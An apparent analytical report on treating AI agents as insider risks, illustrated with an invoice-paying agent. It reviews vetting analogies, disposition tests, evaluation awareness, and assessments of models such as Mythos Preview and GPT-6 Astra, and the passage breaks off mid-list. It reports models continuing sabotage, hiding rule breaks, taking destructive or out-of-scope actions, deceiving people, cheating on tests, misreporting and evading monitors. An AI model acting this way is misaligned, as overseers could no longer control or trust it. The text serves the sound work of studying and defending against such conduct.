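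The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes insider threat as a problem with "no ground truth" and sparse data. Nobody has a reliable list of who was an insider threat, because some are never caught. Any company that copies personnel vetting for its AI agents is therefore copying a practice with modest evidence behind it.

### Martin and Mercer's case for borrowing from vetting

Martin and Mercer first compared human and AI insiders in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a RUSI commentary from January 2025. They argue that the definition of an insider still works if "entity" replaces "person". An organisation trusts an AI system the way it trusts an employee, by giving it access to things of value. Yet personnel-security specialists mostly don't think about AI, nor do AI specialists think much about insiders.

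They then consider how known human insiders differ from one another, such as in intent, outside influence and timing, and find that each distinction also makes sense for AI. A system might arrive with a harmful tendency, or acquire one later from new data, an attacker's instructions, or well-meaning developers who keep revising its prompts. It could accumulate access as long-serving employees do, for example by persuading a manager that it can't do its job without more. Of four qualities people look for in a trustworthy colleague, they think integrity, competence and consistency apply reasonably well to AI, while benign intentions are less clear-cut.

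They are more cautious about pre-trust measures. They write that none of the usual pre-employment checks would "map directly" onto an AI, although some have useful analogies. Their recommendations are mostly about testing and supervision: better evaluations before deployment, models from different vendors that check each other's work, and extreme caution before deploying a fully autonomous system.

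The paper's examples of AI insiders are weak. One is a robot that persuaded 12 others to leave their stations, and another is a model that traded on inside information in an experiment. Martin and Mercer acknowledge that such cases don't require an intention to deceive. Their argument doesn't depend on intention, though, because an invoice agent can misuse its access without intending to.

### The case for treating AI models as insiders

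Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) go further in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, arguing that the insider risk from AI models in sensitive government work is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. Their memorandum comes from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

US agencies define insider risk as requiring authorised access and actions that could damage national security, whether or not the damage is intended. Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models now meet both conditions. The Department of War has put models on classified networks, and agents built by its staff may work with its most sensitive unclassified data. In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, blackmailed people, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere and lied to their overseers. They also make ordinary mistakes, which the definition covers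 too.

Most insider-risk rules, however, refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models at all. The adjudicative guidelines fit this description, since they apply to people who work for or on behalf of the government. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that models may even pose a higher risk than staff, because agencies already have programmes for detecting human insiders. They want the government to adapt what it has, including the adjudicative guidelines, continuous vetting and the monitoring of users on classified networks. At a minimum, they recommend:

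- adversarial tests in the setting where the model will work
- continuous monitoring that reports and blocks harmful actions
- controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring

The government should also define which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and have procedures for containing a model that shows them, revoking its authority and reviewing the case. An agency would keep checking a model's reliability after purchase.

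The claim of equivalence is persuasive about harm, since a leaked document does the same damage whether a person or an AI system leaks it. But the same checks may not find the risk in both cases, and Pistillo and colleagues concede that misbehaviour in adversarial experiments doesn't necessarily carry over to deployment. None of their three minimum measures uses the candidate's past. In practice, then, they agree with Martin and Mercer about keeping the in-trust measures and replacing most background checks with tests.

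The proposal doesn't explain how to adapt the adjudicative guidelines, which is its hardest part. Some of the nine factors would transfer easily, such as how often the misconduct happened and how likely it is to recur. Others, such as rehabilitation, would not. When a developer retrains a model to correct a fault, the result is a new version, so the model under review is no longer the one that misbehaved.

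### The usual checks, one by one

An applicant's documents and fingerprints link them to one life history. A hash of a model's weights identifies the model even more precisely, but every copy has the same hash, and the hash doesn't link to a life history.

AI systems don't have criminal records. Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems. These would be useful for rejecting agents and for choosing what to test. A recorded incident would be harder to interpret than a conviction, because one customer's instructions might have caused it and the developer may have retrained the model since.

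**Work history.** Martin and Mercer compare the model card, a developer's summary of a model's purpose and test results, to a CV. The developer writes the card just as an applicant writes a CV, but an employer can check a CV by phoning former employers. Model cards also report mainly test results, which are more like exam grades than past jobs. The same product's record at other companies would be closer to a work history, though each company gives it different instructions and tools.

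**References.** Martin and Mercer regard a system's reputation among its users as a rough guide, once the buyer discounts the vendor's promotion. A good referee has watched one person closely for years. A thousand customers can observe far more than any referee, but most of them used the model in configurations different from the buyer's, and few will have checked what it did unsupervised.

Vetting examines a candidate's debts and associates partly to find out who could put pressure on them. Martin and Mercer see no direct equivalent for AI, and offer the training data and the values instilled after initial training as the nearest analogues. Corrupt training data can matter. They mention experiments in which researchers trained models to behave differently from a certain date, and later safety training didn't fully remove the behaviour. But a buyer can rarely inspect training data, and it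 has no counterpart to a creditor who can make new demands. For the invoice agent, the better counterpart to a debt is its susceptibility to manipulation by text in an invoice. The company can test that directly, whereas a person's debts are only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a bribe.

**Personality.** Martin and Mercer report that research on the personalities of language models has produced patchy results and no agreement on how to interpret them. Prompts change a model's behaviour so much that it is doubtful whether the concept of personality applies. The most useful finding may be that nearly all mainstream models tend towards sycophancy, because a sycophantic agent may give in to an insistent supplier. Personality is a weak predictor even for people, so a company can skip assessing it and test how the agent behaves under pressure.

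**Deterrence.** A clerk who thinks about stealing could lose a job, a reputation and perhaps years of freedom. Martin and Mercer instead aim to deter outsiders by convincing them that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider will fail. That may discourage fraudsters, but it doesn't address harm that starts with the agent. Among people, this is the larger share. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) found that 60% of the 67 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1990 volunteered and 40% were recruited, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI agents.

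**Accountability.** A company can dismiss or sue a dishonest clerk. Martin and Mercer consider it unclear whether anyone could hold an AI system accountable in a meaningful sense, and they see no agreement on who should answer for it in the meantime. The closest substitute is a contract in which a person or company accepts responsibility for the agent. Such a contract can cover the damage and give the vendor a reason to take care, but it has no obvious influence on the agent when the agent decides whether to pay a doubtful invoice.

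### Why the analogy fails

The most basic reason these counterparts fall short is that a model's past before release consists almost entirely of training and testing by its developer. An applicant's history, by contrast, is informative because most of it took place when nobody was assessing them for this job. Paying rent on time for 15 years is hard to fake, and few people would do it just to get access to a payment system.

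A system's track record may belong to a different version from the one now running. People change too, but usually over months, so their colleagues have a chance to notice. A vendor can replace a model overnight and keep the product's name, login and writing style, so users would still think of it as the agent that had worked well for months.

Copies are another problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 clerks is dishonest and a company hires 100 of them independently. The chance that at least one is dishonest is

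$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

but there is almost no chance that all of them are. Now suppose the company runs 100 copies of one configuration, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that leads it to divert payments. There is a 99.9% chance that every copy is fine and a 0.1% chance that every copy has the flaw. The expected number of bad workers is 0.1 in both cases. With clerks, though, the likely bad outcome is one thief whom 99 honest colleagues might catch, and with copies it is a hundred thieves and no honest colleague. Martin and Mercer's suggestion that models from different vendors check each other would help here, provided those models don't share the flaw.

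A system also has no reputation or liberty to lose. Vetting never has to establish that a person would behave well without consequences, because the person still faces them after being appointed. A model might have learned to write as though it feared being switched off, but a company has no good reason to rely on that. Under the adjudicative guidelines, no amount of oversight can replace a person's integrity. With an agent, the company has so little evidence of integrity that it has to depend more on payment caps and narrow credentials.

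No reference population of AI systems exists with a known base rate, meaning the share of candidates that turn out badly. Without one, even a good test is hard to interpret. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous agents and 5% of safe ones. If 1 agent in 1,000 is dangerous, fewer than 2% of the flagged agents are dangerous. If 1 in 10 is dangerous, about 67% of the flagged agents are. The same flag could justify another look or an immediate refusal, depending on the unknown base rate.

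The base rate of betrayal among people isn't well known either, but agencies have cleared millions of people over decades, and the number of known betrayals gives them a rough lower limit. A company buying a model can't assume that past models are a fair sample, because each new model may differ from all earlier ones in how trustworthy it is.

### Training logs and predecessors as a history

One could object that a model does have a past, and that it is better documented than any person's. Developers can log what a model produces during training. The model also has predecessors, often from the same developer and trained in similar ways, that have handled enormous numbers of real tasks.

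Training logs can show a developer which faults to look for in a finished model, such as cheating if the model repeatedly learned to cheat on its exercises. But the model keeps changing during training, so an early mistake may have been corrected. Good conduct late in training happened under constant scoring, with no real supplier or money involved. The logs are therefore more like school reports than a work history, and the invoice company usually can't see them.

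A predecessor's record is closer to the job because it includes real work, but using it to judge the new model is like using a reference for an applicant's older sibling. It may be better evidence than such a reference, because a developer can measure how closely earlier models resembled their predecessors and can use the predecessor's traffic to forecast the new model's behavior. Still, a developer releases a new version because it differs from the old one, and may not know all the differences.

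The objection is strongest for a configuration that has already been running elsewhere. If the vendor has sold an invoice agent with the same model, instructions and tools to 50 companies, their experience is a real work history. How much a clean record proves is a statistical question. The history also stops applying once the agent is updated, and the bad invoices those companies received may not resemble the ones this company will get.

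The objection is partly right. Logs and predecessors give the company a starting expectation and a list of faults to test for. But they can't show how this particular system behaved when the stakes were real and the assessors were absent, as a life history does for a person being vetted.

### Tests that nobody could run on a person

An agent's lack of a past matters less because a company can experiment on the agent in ways that would be impossible or unacceptable with an employee. Martin and Mercer note that language models are endlessly patient and that automated tests run extremely quickly. A company could plant a forged invoice to test a clerk's honesty, but the clerk would remember it and might tell colleagues. The company can reset an agent's memory after every trial, so it can present the same invoice 1,000 times, then change one detail, such as the amount or the supplier's tone, and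 present it 1,000 times more.

Suppose the agent pays the forged invoice in 3 of 1,000 trials when the supplier is polite, and in 40 of 1,000 when the supplier threatens to stop deliveries. The company now knows that pressure raises the agent's failure rate in this scenario, which it couldn't learn about a clerk from an interview. It still doesn't know how often real suppliers make such threats.

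A company can also replay an AI agent's mistake. When a clerk makes a wrong payment, an investigator can ask what happened, but the clerk may misremember or have reasons to lie. When an agent makes one, and the company has saved its full context, the company can rerun the agent from just before the payment with one sentence removed from the invoice. Many models' answers vary from run to run, so the company should run the versions with and without the sentence several times each. If the agent makes the wrong payment only when the sentence is present, the sentence is probably the cause.

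A developer can also look inside the model. Martin and Mercer mention research with probes, mathematical tools that identify where a model represents certain information. An employer can't examine a clerk this way. The closest practice is the polygraph, which records pulse and breathing, and the adjudicative guidelines forbid adverse action based solely on an examiner's reading of the chart. The same caution makes sense for probes while models' internals are so poorly understood. The invoice company can't use probes because it has no access to the weights.

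The biggest difference may be in tests of temptation. Investigators do use stings on suspects, though inducing someone to commit a crime they weren't otherwise disposed to commit is entrapment. Jaros and colleagues found that 28 of their 83 offenders had dealt with an undercover agent or informant. But an employer that offered a convincing bribe to every applicant would treat honest people badly and might corrupt some of them.

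The company can routinely run this test on an agent. It can copy its accounts system, disconnect the copy from the bank and send the agent fake messages from the finance director requesting a secret payment. No money is lost if the agent fails, and the test puts no innocent person under suspicion.

The candidate may recognise these tests as tests, a problem that an ordinary life history mostly avoids. Job applicants misrepresent themselves, so Baweja and colleagues recommend questionnaires with built-in checks for deception. A model that detects an artificial setting could likewise behave better than it would at work, and Martin and Mercer warn that its training data may include every known insider case. Tests of disposition therefore need ways to detect evaluation awareness, because even a thousand trials that the model recognises as tests may reveal less than a single unrecognised one.

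### Probationary licences

People without a relevant past are allowed to do some dangerous things. A new driver has usually never driven alone, and the driving test takes less than an hour. Many countries make up for this with a probationary period. In Britain, a driver who gets six penalty points within two years of passing loses the licence and must pass the tests again. Some other places bar new drivers from driving late at night or carrying several young passengers. The authorities accept a short test because they restrict what a beginner may do and can easily take the licence away.

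Probation suits the invoice agent better than a background check does. The company could let it pay invoices of up to $500 for three months. At 800 invoices a day, it would receive about 50,000 in that time. Unlike the result of a driver's probation, the agent's result would apply to every copy of its configuration, unless memory or local changes had made the copies different.

Probation serves a different purpose for some AI agents than for new drivers. A new driver improves with practice, and the restrictions protect people in the meantime. An agent with a fixed model and no lasting memory doesn't improve, so if its failure rate is too high on the first day, it will still be too high on the ninetieth. Probation only helps the company discover this. An agent with memory may improve, or may pick up bad habits from careless clerks.

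A probation also shows little about how the agent handles rare events. Three months might pass without a serious attempt to change a supplier's bank details, and the agent would finish with a perfect record on the action that could do the most harm. The company has to test that action separately.

### Type certification of aircraft

Aviation offers a model for candidates that exist in many copies. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration examines an aircraft's design through analysis, ground tests and test flights, and issues a type certificate if the design meets its standards. The manufacturer then needs approval to produce aircraft that match the design, and each aircraft gets its own certificate of airworthiness without going through the whole test programme.

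An AI agent's configuration is like an aircraft's design, and each instance is like a single aircraft built from it. Software has an advantage because copies of a model are identical, while even wings built to the same design differ slightly. But an instance with six weeks of memory is more like an aircraft that a mechanic has modified in service, and it would need its own inspection.

The rules on changes are the most useful part. A minor change to an aircraft can go through a simpler procedure, a major one needs fresh approval of the design, and an extensive enough redesign needs a new type certificate. The invoice company could treat a spelling correction in the agent's instructions as minor, and a new model or access to a new tool as major.

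Deciding which changes are major is hard even in aviation. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a variant of an older design, although its new flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that regulators hadn't fully understood what the software could do. The danger of misjudging a change is greater with a language model, because even one added sentence can reverse its choices. Any approval that exempts small changes has to define "small" by testing how much behaviour changes, since the length of the edit is a poor guide.

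Type certification also depends on knowing how test results carry over to untested conditions, and nobody knows this for AI agents. Engineers test a wing at one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, and they have good reason from physics to believe that a wing that survives will also bear smaller loads. An agent that refuses a fraudulent request for a million dollars may still grant one for $400. Without a theory that connects tests to untested cases, a certificate for an agent can only describe how it did in situations like those tested.

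The company could combine the approaches used to license aircraft designs and drivers. It could approve the configuration after tests, as a regulator approves a design, and then put the agent on probation, paying only the company's existing suppliers under a low payment cap. A major change would require new tests, so the company has to know when one happens. An airline knows when somebody replaces an engine, but a vendor can change the model behind a product without telling its customers. The contract should require notice before any change of model, and the agent shouldn't pay invoices unsupervised if the company can't tell which model is running.

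## Testing how a system is disposed to act

A disposition test puts an agent in a situation where it could misbehave and records what it does. For the invoice agent, the tester might set up a doubtful invoice, an impatient supplier and a full queue, and count how often the agent pays. Since an agent has almost no past to investigate, these tests have to provide much of the information that background checks provide about people.

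### Scenarios, repetitions and graders

The tester writes a scenario with a goal, some tools, and an improper way of reaching the goal. The agent runs through it several times, because the same model can behave differently each time. A grader reads the transcripts and decides which contain misconduct. The grader is usually another model, since nobody can read thousands of transcripts, and people check a sample of its verdicts.

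Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a large test of this kind. Anthropic released the model only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The test begins with about 1,150 scenario descriptions, mostly written by hand. An "investigator" model acts out each scenario by writing the instructions, playing the users and inventing the tools' output. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the behaviour on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving users or using tools recklessly. Anthropic ran every scenario with two different investigators, for a total of about 2,300 sessions for each model tested.

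One of the two investigators was Mythos Preview, which also judged its own sessions. Anthropic found that the choice of investigator changed particular findings but not how the models compared. In a separate check for bias, researchers told graders that either Claude or another frontier model had written a transcript. An earlier version of Mythos Preview scored transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them, but by less than 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

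Another of Anthropic's tests would suit the invoice company well. In it, the agent is halfway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects, time is short, and nobody is available to ask. The test counts both destructive actions and giving up too early. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3% of cases and was ineffective in another 0.5%. The company could similarly track how often its agent pays doubtful invoices and how often it sends good ones to a clerk.

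The result of such a test depends on the scenarios as well as the system. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut each one off just before that point, and had Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, each choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive, but the size of the difference varied a lot depending on which model had produced the sessions.

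### The 24-hour assessment of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff could normally use a new model in their coding tools as soon as a version seemed ready. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic worried about a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) working inside its systems. For the first time, Anthropic held the first deployable version back from agentic use for 24 hours and gave access only to a small group of testers.

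During that day, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They ran the automated audit twice, the second time suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. They looked for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and measured how well the model could evade safeguards. They replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding agents and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security staff tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block.

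The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help with the thefts even under pressure, and once revealed a malicious system prompt to the user instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have done steps it had made up. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

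In the same document, Anthropic admits that the 24-hour assessment caught none of the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in later, monitored use. An early version that was asked to stop one job on a shared server shut down every similar job, including other people's. Another made internal technical material public against the user's wishes. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving versions that came before its most effective training changes. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

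Several things limited the assessment. The investigator model cannot easily simulate very long working sessions, which is where the trouble occurred. The worst behaviour is rare, so finding it takes many transcripts. Because only a small group had access, the model was tried on fewer kinds of work, and the deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Anthropic still thinks the exercise was worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals and more tests inside the software its staff use.

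The assessment was designed to check whether there was an obvious reason to keep the model out, and it did that. But a buyer could easily read "no misaligned goals" as "safe to run unsupervised". An invoice agent with no hidden goals could still pay the entire queue when a clerk asked it to pay one invoice.

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and probably the one with the greatest alignment risk. Both can be true because expected loss is $N \times p \times H$, the number of tasks times the failure rate times the harm per failure. Better dispositions lower $p$, but people give a more capable model more tasks and wider access, which raises $N$ and $H$. A disposition test estimates only $p$, not the expected loss. Anthropic compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous mountains. Verma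 and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that climbers choose their risks, while people affected by AI are more like passengers on a plane. This is a fair objection about who bears the risk, but it doesn't change how expected loss is calculated.

### Would models sabotage safety research?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested four Claude models in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The models worked as research agents inside an imaginary AI company, and each had to complete an entire task with no human involved. In some of the 297 scenarios, the research threatened the continued operation of the model doing it. None of the models sabotaged the work unprompted. The graders flagged a few cases, but human reviewers concluded that these were grading mistakes.

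AISI also gave the models tasks in which another model had already begun a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued the attempt in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Anthropic reports the same rates for the first three models, and 12% for an earlier version of Mythos Preview. When Mythos Preview continued, what it told the user differed from its written reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI doesn't know why.

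These histories were artificial, and few agents will inherit one like them. But an agent could when it takes over another model's unfinished work, roughly as in the case of the invoice company that replaces its agent and keeps the notes. The result also shows how much the form of a test matters. Sonnet 4.6 never chose an unsafe action under the neutral prompt in *History Anchors*, where it picked from four options, but it sometimes carried on with sabotage when it had to do the work itself.

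### The July 2026 incident

Some of AISI's most important evidence about disposition came from a capability test. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Some agents working there on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network had begun acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

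Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). Neither rate is a good estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent, and one bad run made others more likely.

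The test conditions were also unusually permissive, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. Some prompts contained an error that made it appear that the task had no permitted solution. OpenAI points out that the instructions listed which networks were in scope but didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. These conditions explain part of the behaviour, but in some runs agents acted this way even when they had the information to solve the task as intended.

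AISI can't yet say whether the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. The effect on the people who received the messages was the same either way, but if the agents thought they were in a fictional test, the incident is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary work.

A week earlier, AISI had reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated on cyber evaluations by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards. The invoice company should therefore check the payment log to see what its agent did, rather than rely on asking the agent.

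### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 AISI reported a deliberate test for similar misconduct, this time in a simulation and with OpenAI's cyber filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside the scope after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

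Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An invoice agent that emails an absent manager and gets an out-of-office message could make the same mistake. The payment system should accept approval only from a named person, in a form that an automatic reply can't produce.

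OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also cites a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Replayed work is more realistic than an invented scenario, but everyday tasks may include few situations that would prompt a model to misbehave. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's evidence, rejects broad claims about alignment based on tests of mundane use, and makes the same criticism of Anthropic.

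Both sets of results could be accurate. A model may stay within scope on ordinary assignments and leave it when a hard task seems to have no other solution. Part of the difference in AISI's figures could also be due to capability, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. In a later test, reported in December 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test measured only capability, had no human defenders, and contained a configuration error that helped the models. The results suggest that a test which counts only completed misconduct will make weak models look well behaved, so the invoice company should count attempted wrong payments as well as successful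 ones.

AISI considers the main limitation of the September test to be that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes a pass weaker evidence of good behaviour, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. It can also make a failure misleading, since a model that thinks the scenario isn't real may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

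Models don't always mention that they suspect a test. Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicion by translating Mythos Preview's internal activity into short descriptions and searching those for references to testing. In its main behavioural tests, it found them in about 29% of transcripts and 7.6% of individual responses, with another 9.4% of responses ambiguous. In real internal coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 responses contained any sign of suspicion. Suspicion was especially common in scenarios about being shut down, having great autonomy when the stakes were high, or coming across wrongdoing. These are some of the situations where a developer most needs to know how a model would act.

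Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in scores between the scenarios that aroused the most suspicion and the rest. In an experiment on an early version of the model, its researchers also identified patterns of internal activity that distinguish descriptions of a test from similar descriptions without one, and suppressed those patterns while the model worked. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped users with more harmful requests. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and the overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of an unmodified Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, although Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real.

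AISI found that all four Claude models could reliably tell its sabotage scenarios from real use when asked to. Anthropic reports that in one version of this exercise, Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time and Opus 4.6 76%. Yet during the unprompted sabotage tests, Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in only 12% of cases, and Opus 4.6 never did. A tester who relied on what the models wrote would have concluded that Opus 4.6 never suspected a test, although it could identify the tests nearly as well as Mythos Preview when asked.

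The company can make its own tests harder to recognise. Forged invoices should have the untidy layouts and odd amounts of real ones, along with half-finished email threads, and the test accounts should have years of ordinary history. The company should also keep its scenarios private. Anthropic withholds many of its own because future models might otherwise learn them from their training data.

### What behaviour and internals can each show

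Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young sort safety assessments by whether they measure capability or disposition, and by whether they look at a system's behaviour or its internals. Behavioural tests show what a system did in the situations tested, without examining its internals. The invoice company tests its agent's exact configuration, so it doesn't have to predict the agent's conduct from a bare model's answers. It still has to assume that conduct in the tested situations carries over to the real ones that matter.

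Studying a system's internals could in principle show why it acted as it did, and perhaps reveal a tendency that no test has triggered. For example, when early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules and covered it up, Anthropic found internal activity associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. In a few training episodes, the model seemed to be working out how a grader would score it, and none of this appeared in its text.

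These methods are still rough. Anthropic used two of them to detect evaluation awareness, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. An internal pattern associated with concealment doesn't prove that the model intended to conceal anything. For now, the best use of internals is to check behavioural results, particularly whether a model passed a test that it recognised as a test without saying so. The invoice company should ask the developer for the results of these checks.

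### Would a misaligned model have been caught?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) argues that the company's assessments would probably have revealed any coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview. A coherently misaligned model has bad aims that influence most of what it does, even if it hides them. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves badly only in certain situations, which may be very rare, and is otherwise sound.

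The assessors found no sign of hidden goals in Mythos Preview. Either the model has none, or it hid them, or the tests never triggered them. To hide them, it would have had to keep a secret through all the audits and about six weeks of internal use, and it seems bad at keeping secrets. It couldn't reliably protect a password through long conversations with an investigator, and it usually failed to complete secret side tasks unnoticed. It also couldn't misbehave at a chosen low rate under realistic conditions. Anthropic is therefore "moderately confident" that the model didn't hide its goals, but less sure that the tests would have triggered every bad tendency.

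One objection is that the argument is partly circular. A model with hidden goals would have a reason to do badly on tests of secrecy, so we would expect a poor result from either an honest model or a very devious one. Anthropic recognises this problem and says it was surprised when Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on two of these tests. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to have failed deliberately, because it would have had to plan the failure convincingly without leaving traces in its reasoning. But in one transcript from another test, the model had several illegitimately good answers and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. Its written reasoning may also reveal less than it should, because a technical error let that reasoning affect the model's rewards in 8% of training episodes.

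The audits have also missed a planted case. Anthropic has run four exercises in which auditors examined models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. It says the first three succeeded, although in one an automated auditor found only seven of ten planted quirks. In the latest, the model added flaws to code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit didn't detect this behavior. Tests on a fresh copy of an invoice agent that keeps notes for six weeks would miss a fault of this kind.

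Verma and Tkeshelashvili cite the 24-hour assessment and the signs of evaluation awareness to argue that testing before deployment, though necessary, can't be the main means of control. They would put more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

Anthropic's best reply is that its case rests on more than tests. Its staff also used the model for real work under monitoring, where the model had no test to recognise. That monitoring found much of the recklessness that the 24-hour assessment had missed, and it detected harmful behaviour by the planted model that had got past the audit. Anthropic adds that it never claimed its audits would catch behaviour that appears only rarely or in situations they don't test.

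The reply is fairly convincing about coherent misalignment, because a model with bad aims in most of its work would have had to get through about six weeks of heavy use without a slip. It is less convincing about misbehaviour that needs an unusual trigger. A researcher from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also found an attack strategy that the monitoring almost never caught, though Anthropic doubts that the model would discover it unaided. Anthropic's reassurance is based largely on research and coding work at Anthropic. The invoice company would use the model for a different job with different tools, and Anthropic says that this kind of change could bring out behaviour it hasn't seen.

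### How much a pass should change the estimate

Suppose the company thinks there is a 2% chance that its agent has a hidden disposition to divert payments. Sound agents pass a certain test 99% of the time. How much a pass should reassure the company depends on how often bad agents pass as well. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an agent is bad once it has passed:

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})\,P(\text{bad}) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}$$

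If bad agents pass 70% of the time, this is

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.02}{0.70 \times 0.02 + 0.99 \times 0.98} \approx 1.4\%$$

so the test has hardly changed anything. If bad agents pass only 5% of the time, the chance falls to 0.1%.

| Share of bad agents that pass | Chance of a bad agent after a pass, starting from 2% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

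If a bad agent would divert $500,000 once a year, a 2% chance of having one means an expected annual loss of $10,000, which is the most the company will tolerate. A pass on the weaker test reduces this to about $7,100, and a pass on the stronger one reduces it to about $500.

All of these inputs are illustrative, and the starting figure is the most disputed. Without a known base rate, one expert might reasonably start from 10% and another from well below 2%. They could still agree about the tests, because passing the weaker test multiplies the odds that the agent is bad by about 0.7, and passing the stronger one by about 0.05, whatever the starting figure.

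Developers can estimate how often bad systems pass a test by deliberately planting some, as Anthropic did, but a handful of planted systems gives only a rough estimate. Real hidden dispositions may also differ from the ones researchers think to plant.

Evaluation awareness can make a strong test weak. Suppose a bad agent passes 5% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test and always passes when it does. If it recognises the test 68% of the time, it passes about 70% of the time overall. Repeating the test may not help much, because an agent that recognised the forged invoices once will probably recognise them again. The company would learn more from forgeries that the agent can't distinguish from its ordinary post.

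## Forecasting a new model from its predecessor's traffic

Tests with invented scenarios can show that a model sometimes misbehaves, but not how often it will do so in real work, because nobody knows how often real work will resemble the scenarios. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI uses to estimate before release how often a model will misbehave. The method takes real conversations that people had with the current model and has the unreleased model continue them.

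### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
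4. A grader model with fixed instructions checks every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
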